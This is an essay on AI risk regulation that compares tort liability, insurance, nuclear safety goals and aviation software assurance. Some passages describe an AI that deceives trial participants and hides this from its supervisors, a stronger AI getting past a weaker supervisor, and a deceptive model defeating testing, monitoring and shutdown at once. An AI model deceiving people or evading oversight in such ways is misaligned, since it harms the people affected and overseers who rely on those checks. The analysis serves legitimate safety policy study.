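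The final text of SB 1047 was less strict than earlier versions, but it still banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, however hard the developer had worked to reduce that risk. It set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable".

ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments the large AI companies had already made. Supporters could also say that developers already owed ordinary care under the civil code. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, pointed out that the state's guidance would not be mandatory. Even so, Fortune (2024) reported that opposition from Silicon Valley was loud enough to draw national attention. Even if the underlying duty was old, the bill would have changed a developer's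 position considerably, because a written protocol, saved test results and an audit report are the evidence that someone suing for negligence would need and usually can't get.

### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wrote that any framework should rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

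His point about size is partly right, since training cost is only a proxy for danger and becomes a worse one as engineers learn to do more with less compute. The bill allowed for this to some extent by having a state agency update the compute thresholds every year from 2027, though the $100 million minimum would have stayed. His argument about settings is weaker for the harms the bill covered. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chatbot, which a rule for hospitals or banks wouldn't cover.

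Newsom didn't criticize reasonable care as a standard. According to Legal Dive, Wiener replied that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

### What came after

A year later, on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), California enacted another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on new models, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Before the bill passed, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, eased the reporting rules for developers that make less than $500 million, and let companies send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

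SB 53 requires a company to disclose its safety rules and keep to them, but it doesn't require reasonable care. A developer can comply by promising little, and can face a penalty if it promises a lot and falls short, so vague promises are the safest to publish. The penalty is also small for a company the size of OpenAI, which spent about $1 million on research and development every half hour in 2025.

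There is a good argument for starting with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and notes that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Published frameworks could also help in negligence cases, because a jury could compare a company's promises with its conduct and with its rivals' promises.

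The idea of a legal duty of care returned in September 2026, when US senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. The company would have to show, before anyone was hurt, that it was careful, whereas in a negligence suit the injured person has to show that the company was careless. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable", and President Trump suggested that existing law was enough. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws.

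By December three other frontier AI bills were before Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their shared design, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have models evaluated and the government could block dangerous ones. One of the three, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release, so a regulator would decide in advance what a jury would otherwise decide after an accident.

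Other bills would make it easier to hold developers liable. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack into computers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

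Courts will probably be slow to define reasonable care for AI developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the vast majority of injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they create almost no precedent. A jury in an AI case would also have no equivalent of the standards for a careful barge owner that sailors and judges had worked out over generations. It would have only a few companies to compare, most of the evidence would come from experts hired by the two sides, and the model might be obsolete before the trial began.

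### Harm too large to pay for

Reasonable care works badly for the disasters that worry people most. In Hand's formula, the duty grows without limit as the loss grows, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and no court would be left after human extinction. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in Noema that a company has no financial reason to keep a harm from growing once it is big enough to bankrupt the company.

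Weil's first proposed fix is strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* notes that the law already applies it to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. Courts would no longer have to decide what a careful AI developer does, the question juries are least able to answer. The developer would do Hand's calculation itself, since it would pay for any accident it chose not to prevent. It would also have a reason to invent new precautions. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that negligence law only requires companies to use well-established ones.

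Critics worry that this would discourage useful innovation, because developers would pay for all the harm their models do but receive only part of the benefit. Weil answers that governments can subsidize the benefits directly instead of letting companies impose the risks on others.

Strict liability alone doesn't help when a loss is too large to pay, so Weil would also have courts award damages for disasters that could have happened but didn't. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks people into taking a risky drug and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the hundred victims, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages,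 which are damages beyond compensation for the injury.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. C_P / C_T is the plaintiff's share of all the harm that the company can compensate. E_P is how much precautions against injuries like the plaintiff's reduce the risk of disaster, and E_A is the average reduction across all the injuries. In the clinical trial, each victim has 1 percent of the harm, which gives $20 million of the $2 billion. If preventing one victim's kind of injury did only half as much as average to prevent a catastrophe, that victim would get $10 million. A company could therefore lower its punitive damages by reducing the risk of disaster, but not by reducing only the small harms.

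### Objections to punitive damages

Weil admits that courts would have to change the law, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness and judges are wary of awards many times larger than the injury. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, thinks the award in Weil's example, 200 times the compensation, could violate the constitutional right to due process. He also expects juries' estimates to vary so wildly that companies get an unclear signal and may prefer to spend the money on lawyers. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, if only implicitly, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Legislators could also change the law without waiting for a case.

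The method also needs smaller accidents to serve as warnings. If a model behaved well until it was powerful enough to do irreparable damage, there would be no earlier victims to bring a lawsuit. Weil concedes this, and also that the cheapest ways of preventing small harms may do little to prevent large ones.

Punitive damages can also grow too large to pay. In another of Weil's examples, training and deploying a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, and the developer owes a millionth of the value of everyone's lives. At Jones's figure of $10 million a life, with 8 billion people, that is $80 billion, which a very large company could perhaps pay. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the developer would owe $8 trillion, more than any AI developer could pay, yet that chance is a hundred times lower than the 1 percent Jones used as a conservative baseline. Punitive damages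 therefore work only for risks that most people worried about AI would consider small.

### Compulsory insurance and government fees

Weil would therefore require developers to buy liability insurance, and to buy more of it for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough capital to cover itself, couldn't deploy the model. This brings in an outsider with money at stake and makes the company pay for the risk before anything goes wrong.

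Insurers may not want to cover AI catastrophes. By the usual criteria, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts to AI, a risk is insurable if losses occur at random, insurers can assess their probability and severity, and there is a limit on how large they can get. Insurers can't be very confident that an AI catastrophe would meet any of these criteria. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day care centers and towns unable to afford insurance, or to get it at all. If the same happened with AI, compulsory insurance would in effect ban new frontier models. People who think the danger is high might welcome a ban, but it would be more honest to debate it directly.

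*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, but argues that insuring smaller catastrophes would still help to the extent that the same precautions prevent both. Better protection against model theft would probably reduce both risks, but a filter that blocks fraud would do little to stop a model that would escape human control if it could.

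Governments have stepped in before when private insurance fell short. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of US nuclear plants must insure themselves up to a limit, and the law caps their liability beyond it. Weil rejects this model for AI because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Trout objects that the government set nuclear operators' fees by the maximum power of each plant, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more carefully.

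He proposes that AI developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on how much risk the run creates. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000, the fee would be around $1 billion, and a developer that halved the risk would save $500 million. The fees could help pay for safety research. Because developers pay in advance, the fee works even though they couldn't afford the damages later.

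The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including developers. Because developers have a reason to understate the danger, Trout would survey mostly independent experts and could ignore a company's answers when setting its fee. He would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, and under the right conditions people do best under it by answering honestly.

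Experts can answer honestly and still be wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to published estimates of AI risk applies to the experts' answers too. If the experts underestimated the danger tenfold, developers would pay a tenth of the proper fee and invest too little in safety.

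## Numerical limits on risk: nuclear power

Trout's fee would require a government to put a number on the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Nuclear regulators have attempted something close to this since the 1970s, but they use the number as a limit, which an operator can't pay to exceed. This kind of limit, called a risk criterion, is the most direct answer to how safe is safe enough, but it is useless if nobody can estimate the risk.

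### One-tenth of one percent

In 1954 Congress told regulators to ensure that nuclear plants gave the public "adequate protection", and left them to decide what that meant. For two decades they imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about the consequences, and required several layers of defense. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Less than two months later, the NRC's expert advisory committee recommended that the NRC consider numerical safety goals.

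The NRC adopted its safety goals in August 1986, after a two-year trial. One was that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. The NRC quantified "significant" by comparing the plant's risks with those its neighbors already faced. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

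What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives yearly American death rates of about 50 per 100,000 people from accidents and 200 per 100,000 from cancer. A thousandth of each is 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for cancer. By the same figures, an average American's risk of dying in a motor vehicle accident is 280 times the risk that the prompt-death goal allows from a reactor accident.

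The NRC thought 0.1 percent was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern about it. That is a judgment about what people will accept, and many in the industry had wanted 1 percent.

The goals leave out some important harms. In 1983 the NRC excluded sabotage because it saw "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". The goals also count only deaths, so they place no limit on contaminated land or abandoned towns. NRC staff pointed out this gap in 2000 and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but the commissioners never added a goal to cover it.

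The final goals limit only the risk to each individual, regardless of how many people an accident would kill, so they are the same for a plant with 50 neighbors as for one with 50,000. In 1980 the advisory committee had proposed giving extra weight to accidents with many victims by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. A single accident that killed 1,000 people would then have counted as about 4,000 separate deaths.

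### Limits an engineer can use

The chance that a reactor kills someone living nearby depends partly on factors outside the plant, such as the weather and the evacuation, so NRC staff mostly work with two limits on the plant itself. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

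The second limit follows from the first if the containment building around the reactor fails in no more than one core-damage accident in ten. If such a release would kill at most 1 in 20 of the nearest neighbors, their yearly risk is

1/100,000 × 1/20 = 5 in 10 million

which is the prompt-death goal. Research by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, suggests that a plant that just met the engineering limits would be well inside the health goals.

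The NRC had first proposed a guideline of 1 in a million a year for any "large release" of radioactive material, but its staff couldn't find a practical definition of the term. They gave up in 1993 after concluding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals behind it. Defining the event to be limited would be even harder for AI. A regulator that wanted to limit the chance of "losing control" of an AI system would have to decide whether that includes a model copying itself to an outside server, where someone deletes the copy an hour later.

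### A small fault tree

Engineers estimate the chance of core damage using probabilistic risk assessment. They start with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. For each system they draw a fault tree, which works backward from the system's failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must all happen for the system to fail, and add the probabilities of failures that could each cause it alone. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

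Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 50 years and has two emergency generators to run its cooling pumps. Each generator fails one time in 50 when needed. There is also a 1-in-500 chance that a single cause, such as a flood, disables both. If neither works, the crew has a 9-in-10 chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Event | Calculation | Result |
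|---|---|---|
| Both generators fail separately | 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| A single cause disables both | Estimated directly | 0.002 |
| No emergency power | 0.0004 + 0.002 | 0.0024 |
| Core damage from a power cut | 0.02 a year × 0.0024 × 0.1 | 4.8 in a million a year |

This chain of events would use up about 5 percent of the core-damage limit. A real assessment adds up many such chains, including those involving fires, earthquakes and burst pipes.

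Most of the risk in the example comes from the flood. An analyst who left it out would get 0.8 in a million, a sixth of the right answer. A third generator in the same basement would lower the total only from 4.8 to 4.0 in a million, because the flood would disable that one too. Engineers can learn how often generators fail from years of tests, but they have much less evidence about the rare events that disable several safeguards at once.

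The results can also depend heavily on who does the calculation. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, pointed to two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which had the same design and owner. The first calculations made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. Recalculation made it only twice as likely. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in General Electric's reactors had been much less reliable in practice than in the risk assessments.

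### Predictions and the record

The 1975 study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. When a core melted at Three Mile Island four years later, American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. If the study was right, the chance of a melt by then was only about 1 in 40. The accident could have been bad luck, but it exposed a weakness in the method. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. That kind of mistake is much harder to model than a broken pump. In 1987 the NRC's advisers wanted a separate goal for how well a plant is run, because existing methods dealt mainly with its design. The commissioners agreed that operation was vital to safety but thought nobody could quantify it in the same way.

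Like the flood in the fault tree, the tsunami at Fukushima flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment. The plant lost most of its power for cooling, and the cores of three reactors melted.

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At the NRC's limit of 1 in 10,000, we would expect two core-damage accidents. There have been three major ones, counting Chernobyl in 1986, or five if we count each of Fukushima's three damaged reactors separately. This count leaves out some small early reactors that partly melted. A true rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce three or more accidents about a third of the time, so the record is compatible with the limit, but it is too short to confirm the rate of 1 in 100,000 that manufacturers adopted as a target for newer designs. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design that American regulators wouldn't have licensed, and the United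 States has had one major accident in about 5,000 reactor-years.

The core-damage predictions were probably too optimistic in the early years, but not wildly wrong. Neither Three Mile Island nor Fukushima would count as a failure of the prompt-death health goal, because radiation from the accidents caused no prompt deaths among the neighbors, even though Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes.

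The NRC doesn't treat its goals as limits for individual plants. In 1990 the commissioners said the uncertainties were still too large to use the goals as licensing standards. A plant gets its license by complying with detailed engineering rules, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough and whether a safety upgrade is worth requiring. That is changing somewhat for new reactors. According to Mondaq, a rule the NRC completed in 2026 lets applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, and makes risk assessment central to the safety case. The designs most likely to use this route have the shortest operating records, so their risk estimates will depend more on models and less on experience.

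### The British bands

British regulators use two numbers and tell operators what to do in between. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the limits for nuclear plants. If a plant's yearly chance of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million it is broadly acceptable. In the middle band, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable". (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.)

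HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the 1949 court case about a coal mine that gave "reasonably practicable" its meaning. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of avoiding it, and can stop reducing the risk only after proving that there is "a gross disproportion between them".

Under Judge Hand's formula for negligence, an owner could skip a safety improvement that costs £2 million and prevents £1 million of expected harm, because the burden is greater than the expected loss. A British regulator would probably require it, since a cost of twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. HSE doesn't define "gross", but its paper *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* suggests looking at what operators did in comparable cases. Such cases are much easier to find for a chemical plant than for the first company to train a new kind of AI model.

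Under the same guidance, if a precaution transfers risk to other people, the operator can subtract the added risk from the precaution's benefit. An AI company could use this rule to argue that pausing would only let a less careful rival build the dangerous model first.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that critics find the British duty vague and blame it for excessive caution and less innovation. The United States is now retreating from its own version, under which nuclear plants, hospitals and others must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the NRC proposed in July 2026 to drop the phrase but keep its dose limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this was "just removing the ambiguity" and would help companies build new reactors faster.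 President Trump wants many more reactors, partly to supply electricity for AI data centers.

The dose limits still rest on a model in which any extra radiation adds some risk of cancer, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). If that model is right, doses below the limit still do some harm. The phrase gave operators a reason to prevent that harm when they could do so cheaply, which a limit alone does not. The NRC's replacement would require stricter precautions as doses approach the limit.

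### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the risk before they build superintelligence. The risk he means is the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, which he and three of his students call the Compton constant. Tegmark puts it at 90 percent and says companies "have to calculate the percentage", according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

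The name refers to Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of the project's physicists worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the fire would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world. Hans Bethe had already calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible. The physicists' main argument was that burning air would radiate energy away faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, so the fire would go out.

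Compton did not give a probability until 1959, in an interview with the writer Pearl Buck. The Guardian reports that he approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Other writers usually quote Buck's article as saying three in one million, which is about nine times as high. Neither number seems to come from the physicists' calculation, which compared two rates of energy flow and found a safety margin between them.

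AI researchers have no theory that could give them a margin like that. Tegmark and his students instead studied games in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one that tries to get past it. In the most favorable of the four games, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52 percent of the time against a system 400 points stronger on the rating scale that chess players use. The research shows how oversight weakens as the gap grows. But estimating a 90 percent chance of losing control also requires assumptions about how large the gap will be and whether supervising a superintelligence resembles these games.

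Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated the number and agreed on it, they would create the political will for global safety rules. The number wouldn't have to be very exact for that, because if every leading company published an estimate above 10 percent, few people would care whether the right figure was 15 or 40 percent.

In December 2025, commenting on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Stuart Russell asked for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He described this limit as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors, but it is 10,000 times stricter than the NRC's limit on core damage and 50 times stricter than its goal for prompt deaths.

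There is good reason to be stricter with AI than with reactors, because a reactor accident can't kill everyone. With 8 billion people in the world, a 1-in-100-million yearly chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 lives a year. British rules on transporting dangerous substances allow a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, or an expected loss of one life in a thousand years. A regulator would have to limit the yearly chance of extinction to about 1 in 8 trillion to match that expected loss, and no one could demonstrate a risk that low for any powerful technology. Regulators also disagree about how much risk of a large accident to allow. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow only a 1-in-100-billion yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, which is 100,000 times stricter than the British figure.

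### Twenty thousand times the nuclear goal

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate that the risk of human extinction from AI was above 10 percent within a decade. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, which reported this, added that he considered current models low-risk. Spread evenly over ten years, 10 percent is about 1 percent a year. Divided by the nuclear goal for prompt deaths, that is

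1% ÷ 5 in 10 million = 20,000

One percent a year is slightly more than an average American's present chance of dying from all causes put together.

The table compares his estimate with the limits above and the two median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Those forecasts covered the years to 2100, and the table spreads them evenly over that period too.

| Estimate or limit | Chance per year | Multiple of the US nuclear goal |
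|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |
| AI experts' median for extinction | about 1 in 2,600 | about 800 |
| British limit for unacceptable risk | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| Expert forecasters' median for extinction | about 1 in 20,000 | about 100 |
| British limit for broadly acceptable risk | 1 in a million | 2 |
| US nuclear goal for prompt deaths | 5 in 10 million | 1 |
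| Russell's limit for losing control of AI | 1 in 100 million | 1/50 |

If Hubinger's estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be 20 times the nuclear goal. Even forecasters skeptical of extinction gave an estimate about 100 times too high for a nuclear plant. The NRC would shut down a reactor if a nuclear engineer reported that it had a 1 percent chance each year of killing its neighbors.

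But an engineer calculates a nuclear plant's risk from failure rates that other people can check, and a critic can point out a hazard the calculation left out, such as a flood. Hubinger's estimate is one well-informed person's judgment, which no one can check in the same way. People who distrust extinction probabilities altogether would say we learn little about the real risk from it. The factor of 20,000 compares a goal for a measured kind of hazard with an opinion about an unmeasured one, so it can't show that AI is 20,000 times as dangerous as a nuclear plant.

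The two numbers also differ in scope. The nuclear goal covers the risk from one plant to people living within a mile of it, while Hubinger's number covers the risk to everyone on Earth from AI as a whole, not one company's models. The nuclear goal excludes sabotage, whereas deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI. Spreading Hubinger's 10 percent evenly over ten years is also artificial. If current models are low-risk, most of the 10 percent lies in later years, and a yearly limit might allow everything a company does now and forbid what it plans to do in 2030.

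Someone who believes Hubinger's estimate and thinks the nuclear goal is reasonable has to explain why AI should be allowed to be so much riskier. The usual answer is that AI could bring much larger benefits than one more power plant. Jones's calculations give this some support, since the people in his model accept an extinction risk of over 25 percent if AI doubles their lifespans as well as making them richer. But people who live near a nuclear plant get a public hearing and a regulator, while nobody has asked the public whether it accepts a 1 percent annual risk from AI.

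### Whether a regulator could enforce a limit

Koessler and colleagues, who work on AI governance, think a limit on risk is the right kind of rule in principle. A company that has to name an acceptable risk in advance can't decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Different dangers can be measured in the same units, so a company could see that it was spending heavily on a small risk and neglecting a larger one. A limit also leaves engineers free to invent better safeguards, which suits a technology that changes quickly.

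They still advise against using a risk limit as a strict rule for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. A risk estimate above the limit could also require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This is close to how the NRC uses its safety goals, though the NRC has far better data.

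The total risk such a limit allows can depend on whether it applies to each danger separately or to all of them together. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If a regulator applied the same limit separately to AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological attacks and seven other dangers, it would allow nine times as much total risk as if it applied that limit to all nine combined.

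For a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes, which depends on the baseline chosen. If a company can include its rivals' future models in the baseline, its own model will seem to add little risk. Every company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Some AI risks can be analyzed with something like a fault tree. To estimate the risk of a biological attack, a company could ask separate experts about each of five stages, from the idea to the release of the weapon. This makes it harder for any one expert to steer the result, but errors can multiply. If every expert's estimate is too low by a factor of two, the combined estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

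The risk of losing control of a model is harder to estimate. Suppose a company has three safeguards against a model with harmful aims: tests before release, monitoring during use and a way to shut the model down. If each fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But a model that can hide its aims from the testers may also be able to hide them from the monitors, and then the company would see no reason to shut it down. The chance that all three fail could then be close to one in ten. Deception can defeat all the safeguards at once, like the flood in the generator example, but a deceptive model can also look for weaknesses in them. In that way it resembles sabotage, which the NRC left out of its goals because it couldn't measure the risk.

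Companies could collect better data on parts of the problem, such as how often monitoring misses a planted attack. The data would go out of date with each new generation of models, whereas a reactor runs for decades with mostly the same equipment. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates of risk, and a regulator would need its own experts to challenge them. When the estimate for Watts Bar fell from 13 times Sequoyah's to twice Sequoyah's, outsiders had no easy way to know whether the engineers had corrected an error or found a more convenient assumption.

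A regulator could therefore probably enforce a numerical limit for narrower harms with a record of incidents, such as fraud or some cyberattacks, but not yet for extinction or loss of control. The estimates in the table for those risks fall on both sides of the British limit for unacceptable risk, so the result would depend on whose estimate the regulator believed. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the British bands as applying whether or not anyone can quantify a risk, so the burden of proof would decide the outcome. Developers would probably have to stop if they had to show that the yearly risk from their most advanced planned systems was below 1 in 10,000, but they could probably carry on if the government had to show that it was above that level.

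## Rigor graded by consequence: aviation software

Aviation regulators also set numerical limits on risk, including about 1 in a billion per flight hour for a failure that could destroy an airplane. Nobody can measure whether flight software meets that limit, so regulators give the software an assurance level based on how bad a failure would be. An AI regulator could grade models the same way without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. It would still have to recognize how bad a failure could be, which engineers underestimated before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed.

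### Five classes of failure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sorts failures by their effects. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. A hazardous failure could kill or seriously injure a small number of people other than the crew, or leave the crew too overloaded to fly reliably. Major failures significantly reduce safety margins and may cause injuries, while minor ones cause discomfort or slightly more work.

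A separate standard, DO-178C, gives software a level from A to E according to these classes. Industry bodies in the United States and Europe completed it in 2011, and the FAA accepts it as one way to meet its rules. Each level has a list of objectives that the manufacturer must show it has met. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), these objectives cover requirements, design, coding, testing, quality assurance and configuration management (tracking every version and change).

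| Class of failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

In an independent check, the person who verifies a piece of work can't be the person who wrote it. Level A, which covers the most dangerous software, has only two more objectives than Level B but requires 12 more independent checks, so the extra rigor comes mostly from having someone else look for mistakes.

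The figure of 1 in a billion comes from the Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. British regulators thought that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted the Concorde's systems to do better than that, so they set a limit of 1 in 10 million. Checking the combined risk of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 ways for the systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

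1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The limit therefore comes from dividing a rough estimate by a guess. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Besides meeting the limit, manufacturers must ensure that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is.

### One function, from hazard to code

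In an invented example, engineers want a computer to lower an airplane's nose automatically when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, gets too steep. They begin by asking what happens if the function fails. If the computer fails to act, the pilots can lower the nose themselves, but if it lowers the nose when it shouldn't, just after takeoff, the plane could hit the ground. That is a catastrophic failure, so the whole function has to meet the strictest requirements.

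No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, so one faulty sensor must not be enough to push the nose down. The engineers install two sensors, and the computer acts only if both show a steep angle. If each sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will give false readings in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. That is within the limit, but the engineers still have to look for anything that could disable both sensors at once, such as ice.

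This arithmetic doesn't work for a mistake in the program. A backup computer running the same program would make the same mistake at the same moment. Engineers also can't look up how often a new program goes wrong, as they can for a sensor. So they develop the software to Level A.

Engineers write down exactly when the computer may act: both sensors show a steep angle, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. Then they write more detailed requirements, and then the code. At Level A, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains, they must be able to trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement; code that they can't trace back should not be on the airplane.

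Level A also requires engineers to show through testing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This function has four conditions: two sensor readings, the flaps and the autopilot. In the first test, all four are true and the nose should go down. In each of four more tests, a different condition is false and nothing should happen. These five tests are enough, although there are 16 possible combinations. In real programs with thousands of such decisions, this testing is very expensive, and studies had not confirmed its benefits when DO-178C's predecessor required it.

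If the engineers later change the function, they must at least work out how the change affects the original safety assessment. They may need only a short statement that the assessment still applies, or they may have to redo much of the work.

### Three billion hours

It would be simpler to run the software for a long time and count the failures. Suppose it fails at random with probability p in each hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then about e^(−pt). To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers must run the software until a program with that failure rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of lasting so long:

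e^(−pt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3/p

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same rule, along with 4.6/p for 99 percent confidence. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, 3/p is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 340 years, as long as none of them failed.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Even testing 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than 10 copies.

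A whole fleet doesn't fly enough to settle the question either. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years with a failure rate of one per billion hours would have about a 1-in-10 chance of even one failure. This implies about 100 million flight hours over the fleet's lifetime, which is only a thirtieth of the evidence needed.

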